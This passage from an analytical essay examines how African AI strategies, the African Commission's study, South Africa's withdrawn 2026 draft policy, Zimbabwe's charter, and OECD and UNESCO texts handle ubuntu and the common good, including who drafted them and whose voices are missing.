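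Benin's is the only national strategy in which Yilma finds an echo of ubuntu, but most of its wording may simply come from international development. The United Nations' 2030 Agenda, which launched the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, opens with five headings: people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnership. Benin's list begins with the first four, in the same order. Its remaining item is solidarity, which Yilma himself says elsewhere is not distinctively African.

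A looser test would include more countries than Benin. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics refers to living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Yilma cites a member of the drafting group who said they added this passage to include ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Ghana planned to review and disseminate the recommendation, and Egypt's charter offers an interpretation of it. If Benin counts because its strategy echoes ubuntu without naming it, these links arguably count too. Yilma would fairly object that UNESCO's passage is too vague to guide anyone, but Benin's list has the same problem.

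He found a similar pattern in the continental texts. In early 2024, an expert panel that advises the African Union published a white paper with a passage headed "defining African AI ethics". The panel recommended advancing African value systems, but also told member states to bring UNESCO's recommendation into their own law or policy. The strategy that ministers adopted that July includes a plan for ethics guidelines "adapted to Africa context", but no longer includes a commitment to define an African ethics. An earlier template for national strategies, the Smart Africa alliance's Blueprint, had no African ethical principles either.

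Yilma argues that the word "respect", which the African Union's strategy applies to ubuntu, suggests restraint, as if AI were a threat to African values and those values had nothing to contribute to AI's design. The word alone is weak evidence, since people who respect a principle normally act on it. Two other passages in the strategy give his argument more support because they treat culture as something to guard. One warns that AI may misappropriate indigenous knowledge. The other counts the slow digitisation of African heritage as an advantage, on the grounds that it leaves the continent less vulnerable to misuse.

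He concludes that, apart from Benin's strategy, none of the national or continental initiatives refers to ubuntu or implies it. This goes too far, because he has already quoted the African Union naming ubuntu. In his abstract he says, more accurately, that such references are rare.

His definition also makes him unlikely to find African ethics in the strategies. He counts an ethical perspective as African only if its values are indigenous and unique to communities on the continent, so he sets aside solidarity, consensus and freedom from domination because people elsewhere share them. Under Metz's looser standard, which depends only on how often a value recurs, a strategy could draw on African ethics even if all its ideas were familiar outside Africa.

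The sample's small size is a lesser weakness than its lack of any country on the southern African mainland, where the word *ubuntu* comes from. Egypt falls outside Metz's definition of African ethics, and Yilma found little or no writing that connects ubuntu with Mauritius. The absence of ubuntu from those two strategies is therefore little evidence that governments ignore local ethics. The sample omits South Africa, which later wrote ubuntu into a draft AI policy, as well as Kenya and Nigeria. Two French-language strategies were excluded for a reason unrelated to their content. A Senegalese or Algerian ministry might well draw on a Wolof or Islamic idea of community, and a search for ubuntu would miss it. Yilma has shown only that five governments, writing in English before 2025, borrowed most of their AI ethics from international guidelines.

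### The African Commission and the rights of peoples

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which promotes and interprets the African Charter, has a different idea of the good. In February 2021 it adopted Resolution 473, on AI, robotics and other new technologies. The resolution calls on states to keep AI under human control and ensure that its use is compatible with the Charter. It also urges them to consider African "values, norms and ethics" when they write rules for AI. Yilma reports that the preamble gives as examples ubuntu, "communitarian ethos", freedom from domination of one people by another, and freedom from racial and other discrimination.

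Yilma finds this list muddled, since ubuntu is already a communitarian idea and international law already prohibits discrimination. The list is untidy as a philosophical definition but makes more sense politically, because people who had lived under colonial rule or apartheid knew domination and discrimination as harms to whole peoples. In a footnote, the commissioners describe ubuntu as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other", which does not rank the community above the individual. Three years later, another part of the African Union system described ubuntu as preferring community to individuality.

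The resolution also promised a study. The Commission's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) covers the rights of individuals, of groups such as women, children and older people, and of entire peoples. The Charter is unusual among human rights treaties in how much weight it gives to peoples' rights. The study has separate sections on peoples' rights to equality, political and economic self-determination, development, peace and security, and a clean environment. In this framework, individuals keep their own claims, but a people can also have one, for instance against foreign companies that take its data and return little benefit.

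The Charter also gives individuals and the state duties towards the community. Article 29 requires individuals to preserve "positive African cultural values" in a spirit of tolerance, dialogue and consultation. Article 17 requires the state to protect the morals and traditional values that the community recognises, and article 18 calls the family the custodian of those morals and values. The study infers that governments should consider how AI affects families and communities' traditional values. It argues that this "duty-centric" view of human rights will help AI to "contribute to the common good, respecting the dignity and rights of all individuals".

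Those aims can conflict. The study also has a section on AI and the rights of sexual minorities, whom many communities condemn in the name of traditional values. A ministry could cite article 17 to request a chatbot that steers teenagers away from information about homosexuality. A critic could point to the word "positive" in article 29, which implies that some cultural values are not worth preserving. The pages on African ethics do not explain who decides which ones.

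| Question | African Union strategy | Commission's study |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | African people, with special mention of women, youth, migrants, people with disabilities and rural areas; also states and firms | Individuals, vulnerable groups and whole peoples |
| What counts as good? | Growth, jobs, services, cultural renaissance and a stronger African role in AI | Rights, self-determination, development, peace and a clean environment |
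| Who decides? | Governments and African Union bodies, with consultation and a proposed ethics board | States, guided first by declarations and a model law, and eventually bound by a treaty |
| What if a person's claim conflicts with the community's? | Rights always apply, yet ubuntu is said to favour the community; independent bodies should offer redress | Rights apply alongside duties to family and community, and the pages on ethics do not rank them |

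The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adds little on ubuntu itself. Its study translates the word as "I am because we are", which is a sentence of Mbiti's rather than a translation, and links it to interconnectedness, solidarity and respect. It describes African ethics as combining communal well-being with respect for individual rights, a formula close to Gyekye's. It then calls for work to identify which values AI systems should embody. Yilma, who read the draft as his own article went to press, complains that the experts left this task to unnamed "African stakeholders" when they should have done it themselves. He has a point, because four years after a resolution that named ubuntu, a developer who wanted to follow it would still not know what to build differently.

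The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights published the study in April 2025 with a month for public comment, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted it. The *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026), covering April and May, records the adoption of a study on climate change but does not mention the one on AI. The *Final communiqué of the 88th ordinary session of the ACHPR* (2026), issued in July, records a review of draft guidelines on the responsibilities of technology companies but does not mention the study either. The study is also absent from the final communiqués of the 84th (July 2025), 85th (October 2025) and 86th (March 2026) ordinary sessions and the 38th extraordinary session (September 2025). The Commission held other meetings in this period and planned another session in Dakar for the autumn of 2026, so it may have adopted the study on an occasion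 these six communiqués do not cover. Adoption would not make the study binding. The study proposes two declarations, on civilian and military AI, then a model law that states could adapt, and finally a binding convention.

### Is the common good simply national development?

These texts suggest that most African AI strategies treat the common good as national development, meaning higher incomes, more jobs and better services for a country's people. This is largely true of the African Union's strategy. Nyamnjoh and Timcke reached a similar view, placing the developmental state at that strategy's centre.

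In Yilma's account, the national strategies also emphasize what countries can gain from AI. Mauritius's strategy focuses almost exclusively on economic and social benefits, Benin's gives significant attention to development, and the national objectives section of Rwanda's policy deals mostly with opportunities. Digital affairs ministries, which exist to promote technology, led the drafting in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda.

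How AI strategies treat people who lose out is better evidence of what they value than their mission statements. The African Union warns that automation may destroy jobs and widen income inequality, but it still wants firms to adopt AI faster, and proposes retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk. A bank clerk in Nairobi who loses her job to a chatbot would get a course, if her government paid for one, but no say in whether the bank bought the chatbot. The African Union also warns that data centres threaten regions short of water, yet calls for more data centres. In both cases, development goes ahead and the state tries to reduce the harm.

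There are good reasons to doubt that this idea of the good is distinctively African. By the African Union's count, 67 countries produced national AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, and these largely focused on private-sector capabilities, competitiveness, research and skills. If strategies everywhere put growth first, the type of document explains an African strategy's focus on growth better than African values do. A ministry asked for a plan to promote AI will write about how to promote it, whatever its officials believe about persons and communities.

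The word "development" is also too vague to show which conception of the common good a government holds. It can mean a rise in GDP, which is an aggregate, or a shared condition such as a clinic with electricity in every district, which a government could pursue even if doing so slowed growth. The African Union promises both and does not explain which comes first when money runs short. In the Charter, development is a right that peoples hold, so a government that enriched the capital and neglected a province could not defend itself by pointing to the national total.

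The development reading leaves out independence. The African Union's first guiding principle, "Local First", calls for AI in Africa to address African problems with African solutions. Under this principle, the Union also wants countries to manage their own data, because it fears that foreign systems may undermine national sovereignty. One could defend these aims as a route to growth, since countries that own technology tend to earn more from it. Resolution 473 gives another reason by listing freedom from domination among African values. It makes the relationship between peoples part of the good, much as Metz does with the relationship between persons, though he leaves relationships between peoples largely unexplored. The commissioners who passed the resolution would therefore have grounds to object if a country relied on cheap imported models that it could neither inspect nor replace, even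 if the country grew quickly and its finance ministry called that success.

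## What happened when governments wrote ubuntu into AI policy?

South Africa's government went further than the African Union and called ubuntu the guide for its AI policy. On 10 April 2026 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the Government Gazette and gave the public two months to comment. Sixteen days later he announced that he was withdrawing it because several works in its reference list did not exist.

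Officials had developed the draft from an August 2024 policy framework, 32 submissions on that framework, and consultations within government. They called the draft a "point of departure" and deliberately left much of the wording open. The final policy was to set national priorities and norms, which working groups would turn into strategies for sectors such as energy and transport. The drafters expected regulators, and possibly Parliament, to build on the policy, which would not itself have been a law.

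### Four sentences on ubuntu

Ubuntu appears on two of the draft's 86 pages, under the fifth of six "strategic pillars", which covers cultural preservation and international cooperation. It first comes up in a passage about universities and start-ups making products that reflect South African culture. The drafters describe ubuntu as the base for these projects, which should serve "the greater good while accepting diversity". On the next page, under the label "Ubuntu as a beacon and a lens", they write that a philosophy of interdependence, community and shared responsibility guides AI policy towards dignity, fairness and social equity. They conclude that AI systems would then benefit society while being transparent, accountable and less biased, and that AI should "serve the common good".

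Transparency and accountability are good things for a bank to have, but they do not follow from interdependence, and nobody needs ubuntu to argue for them. A bank could explain every loan decision, remove racial bias from its model and name a responsible manager while still treating its customers as strangers. Without mentioning ubuntu, the drafters had already listed the same six principles of responsible AI that Microsoft publishes, in the same order: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

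No duty, institution or remedy in the draft depends on ubuntu. If the four sentences on ubuntu were deleted, the proposed AI ombudsperson would hear the same complaints from people affected by automated decisions, the new regulator would carry out the same audits, and the ethics board would still consider bias, privacy and fairness. The provision most closely tied to ubuntu is a scheme of awards and grants for projects that advance cultural heritage, social equality and well-being, which the drafters propose alongside ubuntu, but they do not make ubuntu a condition for winning one.

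The drafters use stronger language for *Batho Pele*, the "people first" slogan for public services. They write that the design and deployment of AI in the public service "must exhibit" its principles. Officials already know Batho Pele as a set of service standards, which probably made it easier to turn into an instruction.

The draft could reasonably be defended for leaving ubuntu undefined, on the grounds that a beacon is not meant to be a rule. South Africa's judges used ubuntu to interpret the constitution without a definition, and it helped them abolish the death penalty. An ombudsperson might have used the policy's wording in the same way. But the judges had disputes to decide and the authority to decide them, while the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gave no institution the task of interpreting ubuntu, although it proposed at least six new bodies. It also gave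 future interpreters little to work with. None of the 67 entries in the reference list has ubuntu in its title, despite three decades of South African judgments and scholarship.

### Several ideas of the good in one draft

The rest of the draft contains several conceptions of the common good.

| Part of the draft | What the drafters propose | Conception it implies |
|---|---|---|
| National vision | "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa" | Mainly aggregate, though "inclusive" adds a concern for who gains |
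| Digital access | Internet access as a socio-economic right, AI centres in underserved areas, translation between 12 official languages | Shared conditions |
| OECD values | Rights, equality, "autonomy of individuals", fairness and social justice | Shared conditions, close to Rawls's version |
| Data protection | Strict enforcement of each person's right to privacy | A limit on what others may do for the common good |
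| Local personal data | Treatment as a public good, because of its commercial and other uses | Mainly aggregate |
| Insurance fund | Payment for people or organisations harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine | Shared conditions, or relational if the aim is solidarity |
| Ubuntu | Interdependence and shared responsibility | Relational in its premises, much less so in its conclusions |

The OECD passage is the clearest rival to ubuntu as the draft's ethical foundation. The drafters quote 116 words from the OECD's human-centred values, slightly more than all they write about ubuntu. The quotation is in the chapter on core objectives, directly after a sentence requiring people to follow the policy's guidelines. Ubuntu comes 45 pages later. The drafters also want South Africa's "context-specific" ethical frameworks to align with OECD and UNESCO standards, so ubuntu would have to fit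 those standards.

Individual autonomy and ubuntu can coexist, as they do in Gyekye's moderate communitarianism and Metz's later theory. But the drafters never explain how the two fit together, and this matters in their treatment of data. In the chapter on start-ups, they describe "non-private/non-regulated data" as a public good. In the next sentence they extend this to local personal data, saying it provides "market intelligence and many other advantages". Four pages later they call for strict enforcement of all eight conditions in South Africa's data protection law, and for limits on what anyone may use personal data for.

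Suppose a start-up asks a city for the travel records of minibus-taxi passengers in Soweto so that it can predict where people will shop. The start-up could cite the passage on public goods, while a passenger could cite the passage on privacy and object that she gave her details to pay a fare. Ubuntu might support the start-up, since shared responsibility can include sharing data, or the passenger, since selling records of her movements to advertisers shows her little good-will. The four sentences don't help the city choose. The drafters propose compensation for contributions to these "data ecosystems", but for public institutions, not the passengers.

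The vision statement contains a smaller conflict between cutting costs with AI and creating jobs, which it promises in the same sentence. A ministry will often save most by employing fewer people. The drafters suggest retraining, as the African Union does, and add that AI should not replace human judgement in critical government functions. They do not say which aim should take priority when a department cannot achieve both.

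The insurance fund is a more promising way to apply a communal ethic. The drafters model it on the Road Accident Fund, a state body that compensates people hurt in road crashes. If an AI system wrongly cut someone off from a benefit, that person could receive money even if nobody could establish whether the developer, the supplier or the ministry was at fault. Metz would recognise this as a form of solidarity, provided people supported the fund because they cared about those harmed. The drafters justify it only by the difficulty of assigning liability, and do not specify who would pay into it. They also design it for "individuals or entities", and the ombudsperson's office for "affected individuals". A village whose recorded folk tales ended up in a commercial model without its agreement would have no obvious claim as a community, although a relational ethic might be expected to cover that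 kind of loss.

The policy also calls for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference-based alignment, to give AI systems their values. Ubuntu plays no part in this method. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies expects it to align systems with ethical requirements and societal norms. The department does not specify whose feedback developers should collect, so a company could hire raters in Manila or Denver and still follow the policy. The method would reproduce South African norms only if the raters held them and the company asked questions that brought them out.

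### The invented references

News24 journalists discovered that some of the academic sources in the draft were fictitious. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported that Malatsi, in his withdrawal statement, said the most plausible explanation was that the department had included AI-generated citations without properly checking them. He said the failure had damaged the draft's integrity and was not "a mere technical issue". SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported the cabinet's agreement to the withdrawal on 5 June, and Malatsi withdrew the whole document in a gazette notice dated 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that up to six references, or about one in eleven, were invented and that the department had suspended two officials as a precaution.

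The department's own checks missed the problem, and Malatsi acknowledged to reporters, according to Channel Africa, that the department had not disclosed its use of AI in compiling the references. The draft would have required every institution that deploys AI to name an accountable official. It also has faults unrelated to its citations. Its list of constitutional rights that AI must not be used to violate omits the sections on life, slavery and access to courts, which appear only in a second list, of rights that AI may be used to advance. The infrastructure chapter recommends relying on foreign cloud companies, then presents "a contrary view", that doing so would endanger South African data, without choosing between them. The draft left some questions open deliberately, but the missing rights look like an oversight.

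The invented references are much weaker evidence about ubuntu. The ubuntu passages cite no sources, so the false references neither supported nor discredit them. Malatsi withdrew the OECD's values in the same notice, which doesn't show that those values had failed. According to Channel Africa, he also said that much of the draft's content had not been significantly challenged. That isn't an endorsement of the ubuntu passages, since readers rarely object to a paragraph that imposes no obligations on them.

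The two issues could be connected if a chatbot wrote the draft's sentences on ubuntu. Ahead of a hearing in May, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) referred to allegations that portions of the document contained AI-generated content. Sentences written by a chatbot would reflect a model's learned associations with the word more than the beliefs of South African officials. Malatsi's explanation covers only the citations, and it remains unknown who wrote the sentences on ubuntu. The criticism of the draft's use of ubuntu applies either way, because a careful human author could have written a paragraph with just as little effect.

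### The redraft

Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reported in May that Malatsi had appointed an independent panel of seven experts to review the draft. The panel can replace the false citations and recommend revisions or removals. The department planned to send a new version to the cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027.

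The timetable has since slipped. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that in September Malatsi committed to putting a draft before the cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (Van Rooyen, 2026) confirmed that date in late October and reported that public comment would come only after the cabinet had seen the text. The public therefore has no current draft to examine for its treatment of ubuntu.

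The form of the policy may change too. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported in July that the government would provide guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. The April draft had already left much of the detail to sectors, but this approach would make a sentence on ubuntu in the national policy even less likely to have an effect by itself. Hospitals might interpret it as a duty to consult families, and banks as a reason to sponsor a heritage project. In November, MPs on the communications committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which could do more than a policy by giving a principle legal force and courts a reason to interpret it.

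TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that the officials rewriting the policy told the same committee they had no mandate to brief MPs on it. Governments often keep drafts private until the cabinet has seen them, and the public will still get a chance to comment. But Wiredu and Metz both treat the search for agreement as central to good government, and a ministry can seek agreement without first defining ubuntu. An early discussion with MPs would have been an easy way to start.

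### Zimbabwe's strategy and charter

Zimbabwe has a strong historical claim to lead on this subject, since the Samkanges had derived a political programme from ubuntu there by 1980. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched the country's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2026–2030 in March 2026, and in November the cabinet approved a National AI Charter to put the strategy into practice. According to Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*, the charter contains ethical rules, oversight mechanisms and a complaints process. The information minister, Zhemu Soda, said the charter introduces "binding commitments" to keep AI human-centric, transparent and inclusive. A cabinet can bind its own ministries this way, but it would normally need legislation to impose duties on private companies.

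It is not yet clear whether either text invokes ubuntu, or *unhu* as many Shona speakers call it. In The Standard's *Implications of Zim’s National AI Strategy on freedom of expression*, the media-freedom group MISA Zimbabwe names four of the strategy's eight guiding principles: human-centric and ethical AI, transparency, inclusivity and non-discrimination. Unhu could be among the four it doesn't name. In The Standard's *Zimbabwe AI dreams risk deepening inequality*, the same group describes an ethical framework centred on human rights, privacy, non-discrimination, due process and dignity. These mostly protect individuals, and a government could adopt them all with or without a communal philosophy.

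The strategy's main projects resemble those of other African governments. *Zim AI strategy* (Tendai, 2026) lists a national AI competition, a scheme for testing products under relaxed rules, an innovation fund, a central data platform and a literacy campaign. The first three mainly promote innovation, while the literacy campaign fits the shared-conditions conception. The data platform could serve either aim and, like Kenya's health records and Soweto's taxi data, raises the question of what an individual may refuse to contribute.

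Zimbabwe's government has moved towards implementation faster than South Africa's. Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer*, that the government had told all its ministries and agencies to name an official responsible for AI and to plan how they will carry out the charter. Whether or not the charter names unhu, the concept could make a practical difference in the complaints process. It would do so if villagers could complain together that a company had trained a model on their elders' recorded stories without asking them, but not if officials accept only complaints about privacy or discrimination.

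## Who wrote these frameworks, and whom do they speak for?

A cabinet approves an AI framework on behalf of the nation, but a small group of people writes it. The African Union names about 45 contributors to its continental strategy and lists an affiliation for all but three, usually an African Union body, a regional economic community or a United Nations agency. The commissioner for infrastructure and energy, Amani Abou-Zeid, led the work with senior officials from her department. People responsible for power lines and broadband are likely to see AI as something to build and connect, which may partly explain why most of the strategy is about growth and capacity.

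UNESCO gave technical support for the strategy, and five of the named contributors worked there. Only one came from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the strategy does not include the Commission's gentler description of ubuntu. Yilma cites two scholars who worked on the strategy, Rachel Adams and Seydina Ndiaye, for their warnings about the digital colonisation of Africa. Adams is a named contributor, and Yilma identifies Ndiaye as a drafter, although the acknowledgements omit him. At least some of the people working on the strategy therefore knew the criticism of Western AI ethics very well.

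Senior officials drafted Mauritius's national strategy, and digital ministries led the work in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda. Yilma suspects that teams with ethicists would have paid more attention to ethics. That is plausible, but expertise may not be enough, since specialists in AI ethics drafted UNESCO's recommendation and he finds its passage on human interconnection vague too.

### A blueprint with German support

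Sedola, Pescino and Greene (2021) wrote *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* as a template that governments could use for their own strategies. They wrote it for Smart Africa, an alliance of African states with its secretariat in Kigali. All three worked for GFA Consulting, a German development consultancy. Germany's development ministry paid for the project, and the German development agency, GIZ, collaborated on it. Contributors included Intel, Microsoft, the World Bank, the mobile operators' association GSMA, and the governments of Rwanda and Uganda.

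German money does not fully explain why ubuntu is absent from the Blueprint. South Africa championed the project, and President Cyril Ramaphosa wrote a foreword anticipating "better outcomes for customers and society". Of the eight editors, one was a South African official, three were academics at the University of Johannesburg, two came from GIZ and two from Smart Africa. The South Africans were well placed to propose a passage on ubuntu, yet Yilma finds no trace of the idea. The Blueprint does have a section on AI ethics, contrary to his claim that it does not address the subject at all. But it calls for regulation to draw on ethics and "international best practices", which leaves little room for local ideas.

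Donors promote values of their own. GIZ (2025) lists human rights, data protection and digital sovereignty among those it advances with Smart Africa, in a partnership that has led to more than 20 products over six years. The African Union also wants digital sovereignty, so the donor and the recipients agree on that point. Commercial influence is a more obvious worry. Sedola and colleagues urge governments to treat AI-ready data as a public asset and to open up public-sector data. That would help a start-up in Kampala, but it would also help Microsoft, which is among the contributors. This does not prove that Microsoft asked for the policy, but African readers would be right to want to know whether it did.

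Foreign support can also go to work on African ethics. According to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, this Canadian development research funder supported the 2024 white paper from the African Union's development agency. The white paper included a passage on "defining African AI ethics", a task that the ministers' strategy later left out. In this case, the Canadian-backed text had a bolder plan for African values than the strategy African governments adopted.

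### Ghana's many partners

Ghana's strategy has been through several versions, each with outside help. According to Yilma, the 2022 text discusses the Blueprint at length and names Smart Africa as a co-author on its cover. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Ghana National AI Strategy* records that the communications ministry led the drafting of a version covering 2023 to 2033, with support from GIZ and Smart Africa, and that The Future Society, an international non-profit, facilitated. KNUST's *Ghana Advances National AI Strategy with Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* reports that a GIZ adviser later told a consultation the strategy, first drafted in 2020, urgently needed updating because AI was advancing so rapidly.

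President John Mahama launched Ghana's current AI strategy in April 2026. iAfrica reported that it was supported by GIZ, the British foreign ministry, two UN agencies and the Responsible AI Lab at KNUST, a Ghanaian university. The European Union paid for a meeting in March on UNESCO's assessment of Ghana's readiness for AI, according to the Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications (2026). At the launch, a speaker called for an AI future "that is not imported, but is shaped by our own values", as quoted by Aniagyei in *Gov’t Launches National AI Strategy 2025-2035*.

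A country can write down its own values with a foreign adviser present, and a Ghanaian laboratory was there too. But a ministry with few specialists and a deadline will probably start from the text its adviser already has, and borrowed principles may survive because nobody had time to write others. GIZ has been involved from the Blueprint to the 2026 launch, so its staff may remember the earlier drafts better than some of the Ghanaian officials who inherited them.

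### The OECD Principles

African governments borrow most often from two international texts. The older is the OECD's AI Principles, which the organisation's then 36 members adopted in May 2019 together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The members revised the principles in 2024. Neither version is legally binding.

The text has five principles for those who build and run AI systems:

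- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should be able to understand AI systems' results and challenge them.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- Organisations and individuals should be accountable for how their systems work.

In five further recommendations, the OECD asks governments to invest in research, infrastructure and skills, to make policies that help trustworthy AI spread, and to cooperate with one another. Its idea of the good is mostly a mixture of growth, well-being and individual protections, and it values relationships between people chiefly as a means to these.

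No African country was among the original 42 adherents to the OECD's AI principles, and Egypt adhered only later. South Africa endorsed similar wording in 2019 as a member of the G20, which based its own AI principles on the OECD's. The experts the OECD invited to help prepare the text included OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, two people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a senior UNESCO official. An African ministry that copies the OECD principles therefore adopts a text that African governments had no vote on.

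### How ubuntu entered UNESCO's text, and what happened to it there

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has a much wider authorship. In March 2020 the agency's director-general appointed 24 independent experts to draft it. Six of them, a quarter of the group, were African, according to Yilma. That is more than Africa's share of the world's population (about 18%) but slightly less than its share of UNESCO's members (about 28%). The group chose Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as its chair (Burger, 2020, *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*).

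The group published a first version in May 2020 and then consulted the public. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 online responses, over 500 participants in regional meetings, and about 500 more in workshops. Together they made over 50,000 comments, far more than the 32 submissions behind South Africa's draft policy. But these comments came from roughly 1,800 responses and participants, an average of nearly 30 each, so the total better reflects how much each participant contributed than how widely the public was represented.

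According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 102 member states then joined the formal negotiations, and experts from 70 countries spent twelve days between sessions on more than 300 amendments. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, attended only as an observer because it was not a member at the time. UNESCO says all 193 member states adopted the result by acclamation in November 2021.

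Ubuntu entered the text through one of the values at the front. In the Rathenau Instituut interview *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, Ruttkamp-Bloem explained that the drafters combined ideas from three continents. She said the idea that people are interconnected came from ubuntu, and that people who deny someone else's dignity also deny their own. The idea of harmony between people and nature came from Latin America and Asia. Yilma notes that she elsewhere names Buddhism and Taoism as the Eastern sources.

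The wording changed a good deal between the version released to the public in May (UNESCO, 2020), the September draft and the text UNESCO adopted.

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| The "greater whole" to which each person belongs | "diminished when others are diminished in any way" | The same | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
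| Aim | "a future for common good" | An interconnected future that benefits all | The same, "consistent with human rights and fundamental freedoms" |
| Relations with others | Harmony, without conflict or violence | Solidarity, tending towards consensus | Solidarity, tending towards care |
| Protection of "autonomous decision-making" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |

The early phrase about being "diminished" closely follows Desmond Tutu's description of a person with ubuntu and expresses a relational idea of the good. If a hospital's AI system humiliates one patient, everyone else loses something too, even those who never hear about it. The adopted phrase is about enabling every part of society to thrive, which is nearer to the shared-conditions conception. The adopted text also dropped the words "common good" and the reference to consensus, which Wiredu and Metz both prize, and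 added individual autonomy.

The adopted text keeps some distinctive elements. It still calls for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", which resembles Metz's idea of good-will and has no counterpart among the OECD's principles. Some of the changes are also improvements by the standards of ubuntu's own philosophers, since Gyekye and Metz would both want a communal value to come with protection for the person who disagrees.

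During the negotiations the United Kingdom asked what the paragraph on interconnection was based on. The rapporteur recorded the answer as ubuntu, citing three African scholars and misspelling the name of one, John Mbiti. In one of the quotations, the philosopher Mogobe Ramose says that neither individual nor community can pursue its purposes without recognising their "mutual boundedness". The adopted paragraph mentions neither ubuntu nor the scholars, so a Kenyan official who reads only the recommendation could not tell that part of it came from an African tradition.

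### The charge of "ethical colonialism"

Many scholars say that global AI ethics wrongs Africans as thinkers. They call this epistemic injustice, a term from the British philosopher Miranda Fricker. One form, testimonial injustice, occurs when listeners give a speaker's words less credit because of who she is. The other, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a group lacks the shared concepts or the access it needs to make sense of its own experience. Yilma reports that critics also speak of "ethical colonialism", meaning exclusive reliance on an Anglo-European morality centred on the rational individual.

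There is considerable evidence that Africa and poorer countries have been excluded from AI ethics work. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, van Norren (2020) wrote that Africa had so far played little part in designing AI algorithms or writing ethical rules for them. Yilma cites a review of 200 guidelines that found none from African institutions. UNESCO conceded in its September 2020 draft that poorer countries had "been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". Ruttkamp-Bloem said that earlier guidelines had come from the Global North, with perhaps one African representative at most.

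But absence alone is not testimonial injustice, which requires someone to hear an African idea and discount it for being African. The British question at UNESCO could be an example if delegates routinely asked for sources on ubuntu but accepted autonomy without them. It could equally be a diplomat's ordinary curiosity about an unfamiliar sentence, and one question is not enough to tell which.

Defenders of the existing standards can reply that African states chose them. Mauritius and Egypt openly looked to Western standards, though when Mauritius did so in 2018, no other African government had a strategy to copy. According to Yilma, 46 African states have endorsed UNESCO's recommendation. Governments may hope that familiar rules will reassure investors or help local firms sell software abroad, and it would be condescending to treat such a decision as imposed on them. But there is little evidence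 that governments had this motive. Egypt's pride in adhering to the OECD's principles suggests that it wants prestige, but is only weak evidence that it was concerned about trade.

Choice also answers only part of the charge. A minister can choose freely among templates that mostly come from Europe or North America. She may also assume that a sentence from the OECD has more authority than the same sentence from a Ghanaian philosopher. If so, she is doing what Fricker describes, and it is still harmful even though she is African.

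The other defence is that Africans helped to write the global text. This is a strong defence of UNESCO's text, because Africans held a quarter of the expert seats and the chair, and put a recognisably African idea into the first version. It fails for the OECD's. Yilma is not persuaded even in UNESCO's case, because he thinks the agency "co-opted" ubuntu without asking how widely Africans live by it. But if ubuntu has as little standing across the continent as he believes, leaving it out of a document is weak evidence that its authors ignored Africa.

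Not everyone who argues for ubuntu is African. Dorine van Norren, one of its advocates in AI ethics, coordinated UNESCO affairs for the Dutch government from 2016 to 2020, according to the author's note in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (van Norren, 2023). This doesn't weaken her arguments, but it makes the dispute harder to describe as one between Africans and Europeans.

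On balance, the charge fairly describes the field before 2020 and the OECD's process. It applies less strongly to UNESCO, whose experts drew on an African idea without naming it in the passage. The text that governments then agreed kept mainly its gentler parts. African governments had the right to defend the earlier wording, and they joined in adopting the later wording by acclamation.

### Who is missing inside each country

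Giving Africa a fair share of seats would not settle which Africans fill them. Professors, ministers and digital policy officers have much in common with their counterparts in Paris, and may have less in common with a herder in northern Kenya.

Rural people are the largest missing group. UNESCO held its public consultation online or through workshops during a pandemic. Ruttkamp-Bloem points out that even public awareness programmes in Africa tend to reach only people in cities, and that many people elsewhere have no electricity and have never seen a mobile phone. She wants to send "ambassadors" to their communities, as Rwanda has done. The ambassadors would mainly explain AI to rural people so that they can ask questions and insist on answers. A consultation would also have to bring their views back to the drafters, which is harder and more expensive.

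Language also excludes some people. UNESCO's negotiators debated whether teaching materials on AI ethics should be available in "local, indigenous or minority languages". They dropped "minority" because they held that "local" already covered it. Russia objected that this might exclude some speakers. The worry is reasonable in countries where a ministry can meet the requirement for "local" languages by using one or two major ones. Language can also exclude people while a strategy is being drafted. A farmer who speaks only Dagbani cannot comment on a draft that Ghana's government publishes in English.

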